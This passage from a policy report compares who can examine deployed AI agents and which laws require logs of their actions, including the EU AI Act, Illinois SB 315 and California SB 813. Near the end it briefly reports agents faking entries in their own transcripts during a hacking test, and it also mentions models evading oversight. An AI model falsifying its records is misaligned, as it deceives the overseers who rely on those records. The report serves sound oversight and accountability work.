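People are freest to criticise a company when it has neither invited nor paid them. The student investigators in New York did not need employers' permission to establish how few audits were public, and Staufer and colleagues did not need companies' consent to show how little developers disclose about testing their agents. Academics also tend to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

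Journalists can obtain material that companies would rather keep private. The public learned about the October negotiations over publication because people spoke to Reuters and somebody showed it a contract. Such reports are better at revealing a problem than at measuring it, because they rely on a few anonymous sources, who may have an interest in the outcome.

None of these outsiders can normally see a production log, and a developer can close the account of a researcher who probes its agents too aggressively. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, provided the researchers follow established practices. With that protection, outsiders could test a public refund agent by making requests as customers, but they still couldn't see whether its log recorded the blocked payments.

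### How the candidates compare

For the refund agents, it would be sensible for the deployer to run daily checks and for a private examiner, neither chosen nor paid by the deployer, to run periodic audits. A regulator would need the power to demand missing evidence from both the deployer and the developer. Government institutes and non-profits would concentrate on the underlying models, where they have the most experience. Respondents in a Virginia study that Kalkar and colleagues cite also rated a mix of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, although they were judging a system that hardly exists yet.

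The ratings below are judgements from the evidence in this section, and changes in funding or law could alter several of them.

| Body | Independence | Access | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Low | Best for the model, limited for customers' logs | High | Can advise delaying or changing a release |
| Private auditors and IVOs | Low if the client chooses and pays; higher with a pooled fund | Depends on contract or law | Uneven, with no settled accreditation | Little unless a law gives their findings force |
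| Non-profit evaluators | Fairly high, but they need developers' cooperation | Whatever the developer agrees to | High for models, little record on deployed agents | Can publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on funding and publication terms | Deep but restricted | Varies with the organisation | Can publish, subject to redaction |
| Government institutes | High towards developers, weaker towards governments | Mostly voluntary | High for models | Little so far |
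| Regulators | High towards companies, weaker towards governments | Can compel evidence if it exists | Often thin | Highest |
| Deployers | Low about their own conduct | Best for logs and settings | Uneven | Can switch the agent off |
| Insurers | Moderate, with an interest only in insured losses | Can require evidence before offering cover | Unproven | Can raise prices or refuse cover |
| Academics and journalists | High | Public material, their own tests and leaks | Varies widely | Public pressure only |

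## Legal duties, legal powers and voluntary commitments

A regulator can order the refund company to hand over its agents' log only if the company kept one. Of the laws and commitments below, only the EU's AI Act clearly obliges anyone to keep such logs, and only for systems it classes as high-risk. The American laws mostly concern who audits developers and contain little about which records must be available to the auditors.

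| Instrument | Duty to record agents' actions | Measurable standard for the record | Who examines | What the examiner can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Retention for at least six months | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities | Documents and logs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | None | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Information and access to the model |
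| Illinois SB 315 | No | None | An auditor the developer hires each year from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| California SB 813 | No | None | An IVO, if a company chooses to hire one | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | No | None | Registered auditors | Nothing |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Depends on standards the state sets | Depends on the same standards | Up to five IVOs in a voluntary pilot | Nothing from companies that stay out |
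| New York's RAISE Act | No | None | State officials | Required reports and disclosures |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Not its focus | Left to future standards | Federally licensed IVOs | An assessment every six months |
| White House accord | Not its focus | None | Outside auditors | Nothing in law |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Recommended | None | The deployer | Nothing |

### The EU's logging duties

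The logging duties are in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints with this year's changes marked. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the Act's term for a developer, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

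The Act's only numerical requirement for high-risk logs in general is that they be kept for at least six months. An authority would probably object to a log that omitted half of an agent's decisions, but it would have to argue from the log's purpose, because the Act sets no minimum share of decisions that a log must record. Six months can also be too short. If an agent rejects a job applicant and she complains in the seventh month, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the record.

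The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. An examiner can check a log against this list. A similar list for agents that spend money, covering the sum, the approval and the account that made the call, would have made the refund log far more useful.

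#### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The refund agents probably meet neither condition. If the company also let them assess which customers were creditworthy enough to pay later, they would probably be high-risk, even with the same model and tools.

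A deployer's decision can make a general-purpose agent high-risk. If a company uses an agent sold for office work to screen applicants, Article 25 can make that company the provider, with the provider's duties. The company may then be legally required to provide a logging capability that the original developer never built.

An exception also applies to listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. New York City's hiring law, which also let employers decide whether it covered them, is a cautionary example.

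This year's amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it excludes systems that providers intend solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation. Many agents built into products will fit that description.

#### The postponement and the missing standards

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. Cooley reports that it came into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Until then, a company whose agent screens applicants has no duty under these articles to keep any log.

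The Council gives delayed technical standards as one reason for the change. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement.

Two standards on logging were not yet final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects such work to the Act. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of the international standard. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to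 adapt before the first deadline.

It's unclear whether either standard will include a figure for completeness. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. An information model could specify which fields an entry should have, which would help an examiner, but it wouldn't specify what share of an agent's actions must be logged.

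#### What European examiners can demand

For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system before release, and no outside body has to approve it. National authorities can then ask the provider for documents and for the logs under its control. They can also get the source code if they need it and other checks haven't been enough. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

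These powers are strong, but the words "under its control" limit them. The refund company's payment provider has the most reliable record of the two transfers, but it neither provides nor deploys the agents, so an authority would need some other law to get that record.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information from a developer, and fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's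 unit for AI.

Unlike nearly every outside evaluator so far, an expert appointed by the Commission doesn't need the developer's invitation. After an event like the Hugging Face attack, the Commission could probably also ask for transcripts if it needed them to assess whether the developer had followed the rules. But these powers concern the model and its developer, so they wouldn't help an examiner get the refund company's settings or approvals.

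The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding whether or not a developer signs. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own teams. They can do without the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find nobody suitable.

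The Code does not define "appropriate" access, as Charnock and colleagues note, so a developer could give an evaluator a week of access and argue that this was enough. The Commission could disagree, but the Code gives the evaluator no power to insist on more.

### State laws in the US

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later.

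The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require anyone to log agents' actions, but the plan has to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a developer promised in its plan to keep tamper-evident records of its internal agents, the auditor could test that promise, and the state could fine the developer for breaking it. The state couldn't fine a developer for failing to keep such records if its plan hadn't promised them.

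The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require her to work on its premises, and can restrict her notes and copying. If she can't copy a log, she can't analyse it on her own computers or later compare it with a version the developer gives someone else.

She also has a right of access but no clear way to enforce it. The penalties cover a developer that fails to have the required audit, but don't mention a developer that refuses a particular request. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary documents isn't the audit the law requires. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

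The law gives auditors some independence, but less than the system that worked in Gujarat. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large business partnership, such as Anthropic's with Accenture, would disqualify an auditor.

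The whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents when they tell the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues about dangers. It doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor, so an employee who told her about a disabled monitor might need to rely on another law.

#### California, Connecticut and New York

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for designating IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues mistakenly describe that date as the deadline for the IVOs to be designated. The law does not require any developer or deployer to use an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

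SB 813 has two features that suit deployed agents. Its criteria cover AI systems "in operation" as well as models, so an IVO could examine the refund agents. If a customer later sued, a court could treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That gives a careful deployer some reason to pay for an audit. Audits are voluntary, though, so a careless deployer can skip them, and an IVO can't make it produce a log.

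The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors directly. It creates a public register and, from 1 January 2029, bans unregistered people from selling or conducting audits that assess compliance with state law. Registered auditors can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, but they can still accept reasonable payment from that company.

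The most useful provision for agent records requires an auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence or access she had. If she noticed that the refund log had no entries for blocked payments, she couldn't report compliance without disclosing the gap. She must also keep the documents behind her results for at least ten years, but this duty doesn't cover the company's log, so her note that the log was incomplete might outlast the log itself.

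Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, is a small pilot that comes closer to the refund case. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. If the standards covered the quality of action logs, the pilot could test on a small scale whether auditors can apply such a standard consistently.

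New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and state officials can seek penalties. Illinois goes further than New York and California by requiring an annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They call the result a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees three largely harmonised laws that amount to a national standard. Both descriptions are fair, since only Illinois requires the audit but a leading developer can hardly avoid doing business there.

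### Federal proposals, the White House accord and Singapore

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. It was still a proposal as of October, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Another federal draft would override some state AI laws. Illinois has prepared for federal rules by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own, if that standard also requires independent audits.

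The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In early October, President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). That appointment doesn't show that any of the six companies has hired an auditor or given one access to its agents' records.

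Singapore also relies on voluntary action, but IMDA wrote its framework for companies that deploy agents. The refund company would find more practical help there than in any of the American laws. However, the company could ignore the framework entirely, and the framework gives an examiner no right to see a log.

### Whether catastrophic-risk audits reach ordinary actions

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

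If the refund agents overpaid each customer by 450 euros, they would have to make roughly two million overpayments in one incident to reach $1 billion, and even then the loss might not involve any of the listed kinds of conduct. The harm from the email that disclosed another customer's data would be far below that threshold.

It is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable. If the law had applied in July 2026, the developer would have had 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to believe that one had occurred. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and there is no sign of these in the published reports. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack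 might have qualified because the agents faked entries in their transcripts during a test of hacking, not of deception. But the developer could argue that the fakes were small and obvious and didn't increase catastrophic risk.

Supporters of these laws can reply that the narrow scope is deliberate. Auditors are scarce, and it makes sense to use them first where a failure could kill many people. Better controls at a developer may also make every agent built on its models a little safer. Both points are reasonable, but neither these audits nor these controls provide evidence about what a particular agent did.

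Ordinary law covers some of the rest. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether or not the agent is high-risk, the company that sent the email must be able to show that it handled personal data lawfully, and a data-protection authority can demand the information it needs to investigate. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a log of an agent's actions, so the authority may have very little evidence to check the company's explanation against.

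### Whether the law should set a number

None of these instruments sets a minimum share of actions that a log must cover, or that an examiner must be able to trace to a person. With such minimums, companies would know what to build, and an authority could reject a poor log without a long argument about what the log's purpose required.

A logging rule for agents would work better if it named the actions that matter and the fields each entry needs, as the AI Act already does for biometric identification. For payments, it could require an entry for every attempt, including blocked ones, and have an independent examiner test this with seeded transactions. The rule would fit well in the unfinished European standards, because experts can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. Putting one figure for all agents into a statute now would be a mistake, because nobody yet knows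 where to set the thresholds and a company could meet one by padding its log with harmless reads.
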